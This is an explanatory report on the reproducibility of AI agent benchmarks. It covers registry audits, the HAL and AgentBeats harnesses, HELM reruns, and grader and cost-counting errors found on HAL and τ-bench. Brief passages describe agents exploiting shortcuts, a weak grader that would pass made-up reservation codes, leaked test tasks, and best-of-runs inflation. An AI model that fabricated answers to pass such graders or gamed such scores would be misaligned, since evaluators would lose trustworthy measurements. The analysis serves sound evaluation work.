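| Link to the benchmark's source | 96% |
| Identifier of the metric | 77% |
| Number of samples behind the uncertainty estimate | 30% |
| Service that ran the model | 27% |
| Temperature | 23% |
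| Maximum output length | 23% |
| Number of parameters in the model | 3% |
| Model licence | 3% |

These averages give each format equal weight, however many results it contributes. Reporting is worse when counted by result, with the service that ran the model blank or "unknown" in about 98% of cases. The difference comes from a few very large sources. More than 70% of the runs come from alphaXiv, a site built around research papers, and papers rarely report such details in a form that software can collect. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* quotes the remaining 2% next to "less than 25%" for temperature as if they were comparable, but the first figure is a share of results and the second is an average across formats. It also attributes both figures to "model providers", although other people ran many of the tests.

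The audit by Reuel and colleagues examines the same database more closely, so it is not independent confirmation. It covers 101,955 results from 30 organisations, for 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. Grouping these results gave 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, of which 96.5% lacked at least one field in the reproducibility check. The maximum output length was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%. For agent benchmarks, the plan and the limits were missing from every result.

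A field may be blank in the registry even though the information was published elsewhere. For example, the paper that introduced AgentBench, a set of eight test environments for agents, gives limits of 8 to 35 turns. A leaderboard that republishes only the scores loses those limits, and a converter can't recover them. A blank temperature field may also be correct, because some hosted models don't let users set one. The blanks are still a serious problem for anyone who relies on the registry, because they would have to find each original source to learn how long an agent was allowed to run.

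Developers' own results were the least complete. For 180 model-benchmark pairs that both a developer and an outsider had reported, the developers' entries had none of the basic reproducibility fields filled in, while the outsiders' entries had 16.6% filled in on average. Part of this difference may come from how the scores reached the database, since a score copied from an announcement has fewer details than a log from an evaluation harness.

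The median benchmark scored 10.7% for completeness, or three fields out of 28, mostly because only 211 of the 635 benchmarks so far had one of the machine-drafted descriptions that supply most of the fields. Among the benchmarks reported for GPT-5, those with a description scored 93% and the others 11%. Reuel and colleagues conclude that documentation is thin, but some of the benchmarks without a description may have good documentation in their own papers.

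### One tester at a time

Of the 49,865 model-benchmark pairs in the audit, 98.2% had results from only one party, so readers have no second score to compare. Results from the developer alone were most common on agent benchmarks, at 15.1%, compared with 0.8% on safety benchmarks.

When several organisations reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases (51.9%). Reuel and colleagues also report that only 7.2% of all pairs with more than one reporting party had any such disagreement. The denominator for that figure is about 900 pairs, most of which presumably had no metric on which two organisations' scores could be compared.

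The 51.9% is thus based on 181 groups, fewer than one in 250 of the combinations in the database. It can't be projected onto the rest, because organisations may be more likely to retest models whose scores look odd. Some disagreements may also arise because different models are recorded under the same name. On the knowledge test MMLU-Pro, "Llama 3.2" has a score of 20.9% from Hugging Face and 61.8% from Arcadia Impact, a research organisation. Llama 3.2 models range from 1 billion to 90 billion parameters, so the two may well have tested different ones. There is less doubt about the model in the case of GPT-5 on MATH-500, where reported scores range from 84.7% to 98.9%.

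The live site has since changed both its contents and its checks. The EvalEval Coalition now asks developers for a different list of settings, including the reasoning budget, the harness version and the handling of context (the text that the model can see at one time). Its *Evaluation Cards* lists 134,652 combinations, of which 78% leave at least one relevant setting undisclosed, and puts disagreement between parties at 21%. Because of the changes, these percentages can't be compared with the earlier 96.5% and 51.9%.

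### The papers behind the benchmarks

Many fields are blank in the database, but the original papers might still contain the information. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, checked this for a small set of well-known benchmarks. They had found two reports of the same model on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing software, whose scores differed by about ten points. After an afternoon of reading, they still couldn't decide which one to cite. The two reports had used different scaffolds, one of which had since changed.

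They defined five fields and read the papers that introduced eight agent benchmarks and four static benchmarks, which use fixed questions and no tools or environment. They also read the official code repositories. For each field, a paper scored 1 for full disclosure, 0.5 for partial and 0 for none, and its total is the average score across the fields that apply.

| Field | Agent benchmarks (8) | Static benchmarks (4) |
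|---|---|---|
| Benchmark version, subset and grader | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Scaffold and test environment | 0.44 | does not apply |
| Model and sampling settings | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Counts of each type of failure | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Average | 0.38 | 0.66 |

None of the eight agent papers disclosed what its tests cost to run, so a reader can't tell whether a score came from one attempt per task or from the best of a thousand. Seven papers described their scaffold and environment in part. None did so fully, mainly because full marks required a digest of the test environment. Several papers gave only a label for the environment, which, like a general model name, doesn't identify the exact version used.

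In Moghadasi and Ghaderi's scores, the scaffold field slightly raises the agent average, which would be 0.36 without it. They suggest that the field lowers the average, because static benchmarks don't have it. The agent papers score lower mainly on cost, failures and naming the exact benchmark version they used.

The audit is a pilot in which one person scored the benchmarks in a single pass, using only the abstract and repository for two agent benchmarks. Some marks look inconsistent. AgentBench got full marks for its sampling settings and SWE-bench got half. Yet both papers state the sampling method and the number of attempts, and neither names the software that ran the open models. MBPP, a static set of programming tasks, got full marks on cost for reporting the computing used in training, while SWE-bench got zero despite reporting much the same.

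These problems probably don't explain the gap between the two averages. Raising one mark by half a point lifts the agent average by only 0.0125, so closing the gap by raising agent marks alone would take more than twenty such changes. The choice of papers is a bigger worry, because twelve famous papers don't represent the field. They also introduced benchmarks, while most scores in a registry come from later papers that used existing ones. SWE-bench scored only 0.20, partly because its paper tested models directly, before most of the scaffolds now used with it existed.

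Moghadasi and Ghaderi propose making disclosure easier by having harnesses write a record automatically at the end of each run. Their sample record includes a digest of the instructions, a digest of the environment, the date of the run and a count of failures by type, all of which would help with the booking agent. They supply patches of about 30 lines for two agent programs. Automatic recording seems more promising than asking authors to fill in forms, because the software already has most of the information when the run ends.

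### Several models, several agents, and votes

Every Eval Ever works best for a single model that answers in text, and many agents don't fit that description. Suppose the airline uses a small model to sort requests and a larger one to apply the booking rules. The record has only one model block, so the laboratory would have to name one of the two models or invent a combined name that nobody else would use. A commenter asked about this kind of delegation in the July review and was told that support would come when the format becomes more modular.

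Tests with several agents are even harder to record. If the airline's agent and a hotel's agent arrange a trip together, replacing either could change the score, but each line in the file for individual tasks has only one model identifier. Batzner and colleagues describe support for such tests as partial.

They say the same of human preference scores, such as those from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The votes become a rating, often on the Elo scale from chess, on which the expected chance that A beats B is

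1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A system rated 1,300 should beat one rated 1,200 about 64% of the time. Adding 500 to both ratings doesn't change the prediction, because only the difference counts. A record can store "1,300", but the number means little without the list of opponents and voters. Ratings also have no natural maximum or minimum, so the 5% rule for comparability, which needs a range, can't be applied.

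### Complete records with wrong scores

All these audits measure disclosure. Moghadasi and Ghaderi found omissions in the twelve papers but no false statements, and they stress that a paper could get full marks for a badly designed experiment. A careful test may also have a poor record because nobody wrote the details down. Reuel and colleagues worry that developers will present a high completeness score as proof of a good evaluation, so their site gives no grades or pass marks.

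A complete record can still mislead if the grader is faulty. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) examined how nine benchmarks score their tasks. The released grader for one of them, ComtradeBench, checked the form of an answer, or what the agent reported about itself, but never compared the submitted values with the true ones. Made-up values in the right format could therefore score as well as a correct answer. Most of the nine benchmarks did check the values, so this fault seems to be uncommon.

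If the booking benchmark had the same fault, and its grader checked only for a six-character reservation code in the agent's final message, an agent that made up a code would pass. The laboratory could fill in every field of its record truthfully, including the exact version of the grader, and the 62% would still be wrong. The reproducibility check would find nothing missing, and a second laboratory with the same grader would probably get a similar score. The optional file for individual tasks could expose the error, because a reader would see a reservation code in the final message but no tool call that changed a booking.

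## Does a common harness or protocol make agent scores reproducible?

Suppose a rival airline's agent solves 27 tasks on the same 50-task test, against Booking Assistant's 31. A second laboratory could check this result in three ways. It could rerun the first laboratory's code to see whether it still works. It could try to get the same two scores. Or it could build its own test, with a different harness and simulated traveller, to see whether Booking Assistant still scores higher.

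*AI Agents That Matter* (2024), an earlier paper from the group behind the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), uses a common definition of reproducibility, that a paper's code and data should be enough to reproduce its results. This definition covers the first two aims. But working code doesn't guarantee the same score, because chance alone can move an unchanged agent's score by several points. Chance can also change the ranking. If the two agents' true success rates are 62% and 54% on every task, Booking Assistant will score higher in only about three out of four reruns.

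Liu (2026) points out in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* that rerunning released code also reproduces any errors in it. So only the second laboratory's own test could show that the first laboratory's grader had favoured Booking Assistant.

*AI Agent Systems* (2026) lists prompts, random sampling, tool versions and changes in the test environment as things that strongly affect agents' results. A common harness can hold some of these constant and record others.

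### HAL's harness

Kapoor and colleagues report that, before HAL, setting up a single benchmark could take a week, and running its tasks one after another could take several more weeks. HAL reduces both to hours by putting one piece of software between the agents and the benchmarks. A scaffold only has to provide one Python function that receives a task and returns the agent's responses. Each benchmark supplies its tasks and scoring procedure in a standard form.

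A single command then starts the whole test. The harness rents virtual machines (separate computers simulated inside a data centre), installs the software, hands out the tasks, collects the responses and shuts the machines down. Hundreds of machines can run at once. The harness then scores the responses and updates the leaderboard. It keeps the agent's software separate from the benchmark's because older benchmarks often need old library versions that would conflict with the agent's.

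But HAL can't keep the models fixed. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace the model behind a web address without notice. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers, could by default serve differently compressed versions of a model under one name. During the study, OpenAI removed a setting from two of its models, which broke several scaffolds.

The team repaired these scaffolds and modified others that could fail without a visible error. This was sensible, because a crash is weak evidence of an agent's ability. But a scaffold on HAL may now differ from the one its developers published, so someone who downloads the original may not get HAL's score.

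### The first study

In their first study, Kapoor and colleagues ran 21,730 rollouts with nine models on nine benchmarks, which cover web navigation, software engineering, scientific research and customer service. They describe the design as a grid of models, scaffolds and benchmarks. The study cost about $40,000, or $1.84 per rollout.

Much of the grid is empty. The team wrote one general-purpose scaffold, the Generalist, but ran it on only three benchmarks in the first study. Most of the other scaffolds were built for a single benchmark. The team left Claude Opus 4.1 out of Online Mind2Web, which tests website use, because it expected the run to cost about $20,000. The leaderboard has grown since then, but *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) still finds that 11 of its 13 agents (counted by scaffold) have been run on only one benchmark. HAL is therefore much better for comparing models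 on one benchmark than for finding out which scaffold works well in general.

Where the study compared the Generalist with specialised scaffolds, the specialised ones usually scored higher. CORE-Agent, a scaffold for repeating published computational research, beat the Generalist in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, and SWE-Agent beat it in 11 of 12 on a set of software repairs. The Generalist was cheaper in 20 of these 24 comparisons. Its lower score on the airline benchmark was largely due to a grading error that Liu found later.

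Kapoor and colleagues also write in their abstract that higher reasoning effort, which lets a model produce more intermediate text before it acts, reduced accuracy in the majority of runs. Their detailed results support a weaker claim. In 21 of 36 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark, accuracy with high reasoning was equal to or lower than accuracy with low or no reasoning. If reasoning made no difference and each comparison were a coin toss, at least 21 of the 36 would still go this way about 20% of the time. The evidence is weaker still because the 21 include ties.

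The "high" reasoning setting was also fairly low for the Claude models, at 4,096 tokens, when a rollout often uses hundreds of thousands. The study therefore shows that extra reasoning didn't reliably help these 2025 models, but it is poor evidence that reasoning harmed them.

### Why HAL publishes costs

Agents with similar accuracy scores can cost very different amounts to run. On Online Mind2Web, the SeeAct scaffold with GPT-5 solved 42.3% of tasks for $171, while Browser-Use with Claude Sonnet 4 solved 40.0% for $1,577.

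HAL therefore plots accuracy against cost and draws a *Pareto frontier*, the line of best accuracy for each budget. Suppose agent A solves 40% of tasks at $1 per task and agent C solves 60% at $5 per task. A company that sends half its tasks to each will solve 50% at an average of $3 per task. Agent B, which solves 45% at $3 per task, is worse than this mixture, so it falls below the frontier. HAL's line starts at zero cost and zero accuracy because a company can also use no agent.

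The most expensive run was on the frontier for only one of the nine benchmarks. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the cheapest model per token, was on it for seven, but a very cheap model can be on the frontier even with a low score, because the first agent on a frontier drawn this way is always the one with the most accuracy per dollar.

Dollar costs also go out of date. HAL used prices from 24 September 2025, by which time the price of OpenAI's o3 had fallen 80% since its release, so the same rollouts would have cost five times as much at the original price. HAL therefore plots tokens too. Claude Opus 4.1 was on the token frontier for three of the eight benchmarks it ran on, but on the dollar frontier for only one. Later readers can apply current prices to token counts if the counts are right, but Liu found that HAL had counted some model calls twice.

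### Why HAL releases its logs

HAL publishes the full logs of its rollouts, so outsiders can examine a result without paying to repeat it. The logs from the first study contain 2.5 billion tokens of model calls, or roughly 115,000 per rollout. HAL encrypts the files to keep web crawlers from collecting the test material, but provides a decryption script on its site.

The HAL team searched a sample of the logs with Docent, a tool that uses language models to find particular kinds of behaviour. They found shortcuts, as well as problems that could affect whether a rerun gives the same score. In three of the benchmarks, agents met at least one obstacle, such as a crashing browser or a missing file, in about 40% of failed tasks. Not every obstacle caused the failure, but the same agent might well score higher with a more stable browser.

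The logs also showed that a scaffold's instructions conflicted with those of AssistantBench, a test of web research. AssistantBench tells agents to return a blank answer if they can't find the information, but the scaffold told them to return an answer anyway and mark it "false". Some models then explained why they were abstaining, and the grader treated the explanation as a wrong answer. Another laboratory using the same scaffold would reproduce this loss of points.

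In another case, the team found that a scaffold for the airline benchmark included real test tasks among its worked examples. It removed the scaffold's results, but had already paid for the runs.

A repeatable score can be far from the correct one. On CORE-Bench Hard, Claude Opus 4.5 running in Claude Code scored 77.8% with the automatic grader. After Kapoor and colleagues corrected grading errors by hand, its score rose to 95.5%, and they declared the benchmark solved.

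HAL now has 26,597 rollouts, but the team has stopped adding new models and is studying agents' reliability instead. The team archived the code repository in July 2026, according to Liu. The code is still public, but rerunning it will probably get harder as companies retire models and change their services, because nobody is making the sort of repairs the first study needed.

### Rerunning HELM

Language models without tools should be easier to retest than agents. Batzner and colleagues retested three models on fourteen HELM benchmarks, where each task was a single prompt and a single response. They ran the models locally, converted HELM's published records and their own to the Every Eval Ever format, and matched the tasks by content. Then they counted how often a model got the same score on the same task in both sets of records.

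On one benchmark, Entity-Matching, none of the tasks could be matched between the two runs. HELM's recipe draws examples from Abt–Buy, a dataset for recognising when two product listings describe the same item. The recipe was the same in both runs, but the order of the rows had changed somewhere in the software that processes the data, so the recipe picked different examples. If the records had contained only average scores, the two runs would have looked like the same test.

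A second mismatch came from how the models were served. On a reasoning benchmark, HELM's official records for the Pythia model contain empty responses, all scored zero. The local copy of the model produced answers and got low scores above zero. The official zeros came from a fault in running the model, but a reader of the leaderboard would have taken them for a lack of ability.

On WikiFact, a test of factual knowledge, about 92% of the scores agreed, and Batzner and colleagues attribute the mismatches to random sampling. If every score is 0 or 1, the two averages can differ by at most about 8 percentage points, and may be equal if the mismatches cancel out. Some smaller disagreements remained on other benchmarks, and the team couldn't always trace the cause because the official records lacked details of how the models had been served.

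Small differences like these can grow when an agent takes many actions in a row. If two runs had a 92% chance of choosing the same action at each step, they would still be on the same path after ten steps only 43% of the time (0.92¹⁰). Both runs might still rebook the flight through different actions, so their scores could agree more often than their paths. But even a comparison of single answers, where the software had fewer places to go wrong, revealed a changed test set and a batch of empty responses.

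### AgentBeats: a test run by an agent

To use HAL, developers fit their agents to its Python function. In *AgentBeats*, Liu, Tu and colleagues (2026) propose running the test through protocols that agents may already support. They call this approach "agentified agent assessment" and built the AgentBeats platform for it. An *assessor agent* holds the tasks and the scoring rules. It sends work to the tested agent over A2A, the protocol behind agent cards, and provides tools over MCP.

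The main benefit is less integration work. An agent tested on ten benchmarks may need ten separate adaptations today, according to the AgentBeats documentation. With 20 agents and 10 benchmarks, that could mean 20 × 10 = 200 adaptations. If everyone supports one interface, each agent and each benchmark needs only one adaptation, for a total of 20 + 10 = 30. *Agentified Assessment of Logical Reasoning Agents* (2026), which uses the approach to test logical reasoning, describes this saving as the approach's main value and notes that traditional benchmarks can handle operational problems such as timeouts just as well.

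HAL's Python function gives much the same saving. A2A's advantage is that a company may already use it in its product, so the tested agent can be closer to the one customers use. But Booking Assistant would still have to replace the airline's reservation system with the benchmark's fictional one, and its own tools with the assessor's, so AgentBeats' claim that its tests directly reflect performance in production is too strong. Other platforms also have their own interfaces, so there is no single standard yet.

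### From registration to published score

The AgentBeats tutorial uses an airline benchmark as its example, so Booking Assistant can follow it almost exactly.

1. The benchmark's author packages the assessor as a *container*, a bundle that holds a program and the libraries it needs. The author registers the container on AgentBeats and receives an ID.
2. The author creates a public repository on GitHub for the leaderboard and connects it to AgentBeats.
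3. The airline packages and registers Booking Assistant in the same way.
4. The airline fills in a short scenario file with the two IDs, the access keys and settings such as the number of tasks.
5. When the airline uploads this file, GitHub starts both containers in a clean environment. For each task, the assessor creates a simulated traveller and runs the conversation between the traveller, Booking Assistant and the booking tools. According to RDI Foundation's *Tau2 Green Agent*, it then decides whether the agent succeeded, and it finally returns the pass rate, the result for each task and the time taken.
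6. GitHub saves the results as a file, and the airline asks to add them to the leaderboard. They count only if the benchmark's author accepts them.
7. AgentBeats reads the accepted file and updates the public table.

This design works well for the first aim, rerunning the same code, because another laboratory can take the scenario file and start the same test without writing any software. But the file identifies each agent only by its AgentBeats ID, and developers can edit an agent's entry, so a later tester would also need a digest of the container. That digest would not cover a hosted model, which runs outside the container. The tutorial's example appears to call such a model with its OpenAI key.

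A worse problem is that the tutorial's sample leaderboard query keeps only each agent's best run, so an agent can rise simply by retaking the test. On the example's three tasks, an agent with a 62% chance of solving each would get a perfect score in 24% of runs, but would have a 74% chance of at least one perfect score in five runs. With 50 tasks, the same agent's best of five runs would average about 70%. The query also adds up the tasks from all of an agent's runs, so after five runs the table could show "100%" beside "15 tasks" when the agent had solved three out of three in its best run. Authors can write their own queries and should replace this one.

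Liu, Tu and colleagues tested the system in a five-month open competition that attracted 298 assessor agents in 12 categories and 467 agents to be tested. This turnout is strong evidence that people can build for the shared interface, but weaker evidence about whether the agents' scores would repeat. In a separate case study of coding agents, the team found that its results agreed with the public record and added some direct comparisons that had been missing.

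### How much an outsider can repeat

Many companies won't publish a container of their product. Liu, Tu and colleagues identify five operating modes for AgentBeats, intended to make standard tests workable under real limits on openness, privacy and reproducibility. If a company publishes its container, other people can rerun the agent, but they can also take it apart to look for its instructions. If the company keeps the agent on its own computers and supplies only an address, the instructions stay private, but the company can change them between tests. A benchmark's author also faces a trade-off, because keeping the tasks secret makes them harder to train for but prevents outsiders from checking whether the grader marks them correctly.

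*AstaBench* (2025), a set of tests for agents that do scientific research, sorts agents into four classes of openness, a useful scale for the agent's side of the reproducibility problem.

| What the developer makes available | What an outsider can do |
|---|---|
| Agent code and model weights | Reproduce the whole system |
| Agent code, with a closed model | Reproduce part of it |
| Access for other programs, but no code | Check the results, but not reproduce the method |
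| Only a screen for human users | Neither inspect the code nor run automated tests through an official connection |

A container doesn't fit neatly into these classes, because it can let others run an agent without giving them readable code. If Booking Assistant's container called a closed model, it would be near the second class.

### Variation from the assessor

An assessor that uses a language model can behave differently from one run to the next. For example, a simulated traveller might mention a second passenger at the start of one conversation and only after the booking in another, which makes the second conversation harder even though the task is the same. Benchmarks such as τ-bench already had this problem with their simulated customers. If the assessor also uses a model for grading, that can add more variation.

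Suppose a model grades the booking tasks, and wrongly fails 5% of the good attempts and wrongly passes 5% of the bad ones. An agent with a true success rate of 62% will then score about 61% on average:

0.62 × 0.95 + 0.38 × 0.05 ≈ 0.61

If an update makes the grader more lenient, so that it passes 15% of bad attempts, the same agent will score about 65%, and the leaderboard will show a four-point improvement. A program that checks the database would avoid this error, and the AgentBeats approach allows assessors to use one.

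*When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) audits a widely used agent benchmark and warns more generally that a harness, like any software, can have faults, and that people may mistake a change in the harness for a change in the agent. Even the language the simulated user speaks is a harness setting. *Agentified Assessment of Logical Reasoning Agents* lists as an advantage that an assessor can evolve without breaking the agents it tests. This is also a risk for a leaderboard, because the agents will keep running after an update and their scores may shift without any error message. One precaution would be to run a few fixed agents with downloadable models through every new version of the assessor. If their scores changed by more than chance would explain, the new results would need a separate table.

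### The case against one harness

A shared harness can be unfair to agents that don't work as its designers expected. *AI Agents That Matter* found that evaluation scripts often rely on assumptions about agent design that some agents don't meet. Spending rules, for example, affect the ranking whether or not the harness sets a limit. The developers of SWE-Agent set a limit of $4 per task. If a harness applied that limit to everyone, it would cut off an agent that normally spends $6 on a careful check of its work. Without a limit, developers could raise their score by paying for more attempts.

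*Do More Agents Help?* (2026) rebuilt six published designs for teams of agents on a common base, with the same models, tools and grading. This makes it easier to see what the team structure contributes. But the measurements apply to the rebuilt versions, as the paper makes clear. A team that does badly there might do better with the tools its developers chose.

*When Agents Fail* (2026) gives every agent the same tool permissions, budgets and stopping conditions, but lets each scaffold keep its own prompts, memory management and control loop. This seems the better approach for a buyer, who will get the scaffold as its developer built it. Each combination of model and scaffold attempts every task four times, and the main comparison has 35,472 planned attempts on six benchmarks.

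Some settings can probably differ between runs without affecting scores. *AgentCompass* (2026), another shared test system, separates settings that change an agent's behaviour from those that only affect how the test runs, such as the number of tasks in progress at once. Changing the second kind doesn't invalidate earlier results. But these settings can sometimes affect scores too. HAL doesn't report how long agents take, because it runs so many in parallel that they may hit the model companies' rate limits. If a benchmark had a time limit, the resulting delays could turn successes into failures.

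The HAL group published a survey co-written by Kapoor, *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation*, in October 2026. According to Liu, the survey warns that a widely adopted framework concentrates the influence of its default metrics. It also says that harnesses and automatic graders need scrutiny of their own, and recommends version control for every part of a benchmark. It cites HAL's standardised cost reporting as an example of shared infrastructure. Liu found the double counting in that same cost column, so every reader who relied on it got the same wrong figures.

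LLaMA-65B's MMLU score depended on how the software read its answers, which nobody would have noticed in 2023 if the whole field had used one harness. For an important claim, such as that Booking Assistant is better than its rival, a second harness built by a different team is therefore a better check than another run on the first. The computing may cost little compared with the labour. By HAL's figures, an average run of ScienceAgentBench, its cheapest benchmark, cost $13, while building the second harness could take a week of someone's time. To keep the check independent, the team would have to write its own grader instead of copying the first one.

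## How can grading and reporting code change a ranking?

Suppose a laboratory has saved 100 rollouts of Booking Assistant. Its grader scores 50 of them and passes 30. Because of a fault, the grader never runs on the other 50, and the harness stores them as failures. The laboratory publishes a score of 30 out of 100, or 30%. If all the ungraded rollouts really failed, 30% is correct. If they all succeeded, the true score is 80%. In general, if the grader reached a share g of the rollouts and the published score is p, the true score lies between

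p and p + (1 − g)

A rival with a fully graded score of 45% could therefore be better or worse than Booking Assistant. Leaving out the ungraded rollouts would give 30 out of 50, or 60%, but that is right only if they succeeded as often as the graded ones. A fault that depends on how a conversation ends probably affects successes and failures at different rates. To find the actual score, the laboratory has to grade the other 50 rollouts, which it can do from the saved logs without running the agent again.

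### Rollouts that never reached the grader

Something similar happened on HAL, whose team ran nine models on τ-bench's airline tasks with two scaffolds, the general-purpose Generalist and the benchmark-specific Tool-Calling. On the 41 tasks whose reference solution reads or changes the database, the Generalist scored 13 points lower overall and did worse with eight of the nine models. Liu reanalysed HAL's released logs and traced the gap to the grader, though a reader who saw only the scores could easily conclude that general-purpose agents do badly at specialised work.

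τ-bench computes a score only when a conversation formally ends. This happens when the agent calls a tool that closes the conversation, such as a transfer to a human employee, or when the simulated customer replies with a stop marker. The Generalist runs its own loop, sends one closing message and exits. Unless it has transferred the customer, the simulated customer usually doesn't send the marker, so the grader never compares the databases and the harness stores a zero. The grader scored 98% of Tool-Calling's rollouts but only 51% of the Generalist's. The ungraded rollouts had a median of nine actions, far below any step limit, so the agent hadn't simply run out of steps.

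Liu replayed the agent's recorded actions in the benchmark's environment and scored them with the benchmark's rule. The Generalist's score across all its runs rose from 30% to 43%. Dropping the ungraded rollouts instead would have given about 59% (0.30 / 0.51), which is further from the corrected 43% than the published 30%. Tool-Calling's score barely changed, and the 13-point gap between the two agents on the nine models they shared became a tie.

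| Model | Generalist, published | Generalist, all graded | Tool-Calling, regraded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52% | 60% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 37% | 50% | 51% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 10% | 24% | 31% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 17% | 37% | 38% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 20% | 32% | 22% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | 27% | 29% |
| GPT-5 | 34% | 43% | 44% |
| o3 | 20% | 38% | 49% |
| o4-mini | 18% | 38% | 41% |

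The Generalist scaffold still scores lower with seven models, but the gap is two points or less for four of them. Each of its scores is based on 40 to 82 rollouts, which is too few to confirm such small differences. Full grading changes the order of the two scaffolds only for Gemini 2.0 Flash, but it reverses the order of 48 of the 351 possible pairs among the 27 individual runs.

Most of the extra passes come from tasks whose correct solution only looks something up. τ-bench passes these whenever the database is unchanged at the end, even if the agent did nothing useful. The same rule applies to Tool-Calling, so the comparison is fair, but 43% overstates the Generalist's ability. On tasks that require a change to the database, the Generalist's score rose only from 28% to 33%. This smaller rise is the most convincing part of the result, because all 23 newly passed rollouts contain the required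 change among the agent's own tool calls.

On rollouts that HAL had already graded, the replay matched the recorded score for 97% of Tool-Calling's rollouts but only 84% of the Generalist's. In almost all of the Generalist's mismatches, the replay failed a rollout that the original grader had passed, so the correction may be too small.

Even complete grading can produce wrong scores if the answer key is wrong. HAL's reliability page for the benchmark, *τ-bench (airline, original)*, lists known problems in 24 of the 50 tasks, such as incorrect answers or contradictory policies, and offers a subset of the other 26.

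### Model calls counted twice

A different fault made HAL's cost column count the same tokens twice. When a scaffold calls a model, the request often passes through a wrapper library and then through the model company's own client software. HAL's logging tool recorded the call at both layers, with the same response and token count each time, and the harness added the two counts together.

Liu compared the reported usage with the total from top-level calls only. In 70 of 134 runs, the reported figure was exactly twice the true one, and in 46 it was correct. The fault depended on the scaffold and the model's provider, so it changed the reported costs of some agents but not others. If HAL had doubled every cost, the order of the agents would have stayed the same.

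HAL's *TAU-bench Airline* table lists Tool-Calling with Claude Opus 4.1 at $149.98 with high reasoning and $69.78 without. Liu found that HAL had doubled the high-reasoning cost, which was actually $74.99. A buyer can't tell from the table whether HAL also doubled the $69.78 figure. High reasoning costs 7% more if it didn't, and more than twice as much if it did.

Larger cost differences between agents remain after overstated costs are corrected. On HAL's *SciCode* table, which covers scientific programming, o3 in a tool-using scaffold and o4-mini in a "zero-shot" scaffold both solve 9.23% of the problems, at listed costs of $111.11 and $1.74. Liu found that the listed costs were correct for all ten zero-shot runs but about double the true cost for most runs of the other two scaffolds. Halving the $111.11 would still leave the o3 agent about 32 times as expensive.

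The HAL team had noticed the duplicate calls when it prepared its logs for analysis and removed them from those logs, but the code for the cost column still counted them.

### The grader's actions in the agent's log

τ-bench produces the correct final database for a booking task by resetting the data and running the reference solution through the same function that runs the agent's actions. That function adds every action to a list. HAL saved the list as the agent's actions, although the grader had added the reference solution's actions to it.

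Liu compared these lists with the tool calls in the models' output and found the grader's actions in 68% of 2,334 airline records. In 58 records, the agent had called no tools, but its list contained the complete correct solution. Someone studying how agents solve these tasks would count those 58 as flawless attempts, and someone training a model on such records would include the grader's solutions in the training data.

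This fault didn't change HAL's published accuracy, but it can make any later analysis of the lists unreliable. Replaying the stored actions gave the recorded score in only 70% of records where the reference solution had at least two ordinary steps. After Liu removed the grader's actions, agreement rose to 92%.

Cleaning the lists is hard because the grader's actions aren't always at the end. They usually are, so Liu's first audit looked for them only there. But after a transfer to a human employee, the harness adds the agent's closing message once the grader has finished. The first audit therefore wrongly classed 73 Generalist rollouts as ungraded, and Liu later published a correction.

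### New grading code on old rollouts

When a benchmark's maintainers fix a grader, they can regrade saved rollouts so that old and new results stay comparable. τ²-bench includes a command for this. Liu tested the command on public files with four versions of the software and found three cases in which regrading changed scores or rankings.

The developers announced the change to the banking tasks and warned that scores from before and after release 1.0.1 weren't comparable. Liu found that the new code turned some failures into passes but no passes into failures, so a model's score could rise even though the model hadn't improved. The change helped some models more than others, which reversed the order of 4 of the 136 pairs among 17 submissions and moved Gemini 3 Flash from ninth place to a tie for fifth.

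Release 1.0.0 changed the scoring criteria for 14 of the 50 airline tasks. The release notes listed the fixes but didn't warn about comparing scores with those from earlier releases. When Liu regraded four older result files, 77 of 800 results changed, some up and some down. The score changes ranged from −7 to +2.5 points, and GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet swapped places in the ranking.

The regrading command has a bug that affects some telecom results. Some agents do the telecom tasks in "solo mode", using the customer's tools themselves instead of working with a simulated customer. The command detects solo mode by checking for one particular agent name. Four files came from a closely related solo agent with a different name, so the command rebuilt the test environment without the customer's tools, and every replayed call to one of those tools failed. The command printed a warning for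 each failed call but still produced a final score. The four scores fell by 59 to 82 points, in one case from 99% to 17%. A similar file with the expected agent name kept its original score, which is good evidence that the name check caused the drops.

Coding benchmark results can also drift because some graders download packages while running software tests on the agent's code. *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (2026) points out that these results depend on outside repositories that can change. The same code could pass in March and fail in June. The paper describes a simple control for test environments, which is to check that the reference solution still passes and an empty solution still fails. A similar control would probably have caught the telecom fault if it had included a successful rollout from the unrecognised solo agent.

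### Corrections beside the old numbers

Liu reported the three HAL errors on 3 September 2026. On 7 October a maintainer replied that the team had reproduced all three and added notes to the leaderboard. In the notes, the team says that the cost column is too high in some rows and hasn't been recalculated. The team also describes the Generalist's airline scores as a lower bound that readers shouldn't compare directly with Tool-Calling's, and tells users to remove the reference actions from the logs.

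The response was quick and candid, but it left the scores and archives unchanged. In mid-November, *HAL*'s front page still showed the old costs. Someone who had downloaded the logs in August, or copied a cost into a paper, would never see the notes. Liu suggests putting a correction file inside the dataset, so that anyone who downloads the logs later also gets the correction.

As of 3 November, the maintainers of τ-bench and τ²-bench hadn't replied to Liu's reports. A volunteer had written a fix for the telecom fault, but the maintainers hadn't adopted it.

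Liu expects similar errors on other leaderboards, since every interactive benchmark needs a way to determine when a conversation has ended, and many log model calls in layers. This is a reasonable inference from how the software works, but the evidence comes from only two leaderboards. Liu also found no error large enough to change which generation of models is stronger. Errors are more likely to change the order in close comparisons, such as between two scaffolds or two models of similar cost.

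### Failed runs in fifty repositories

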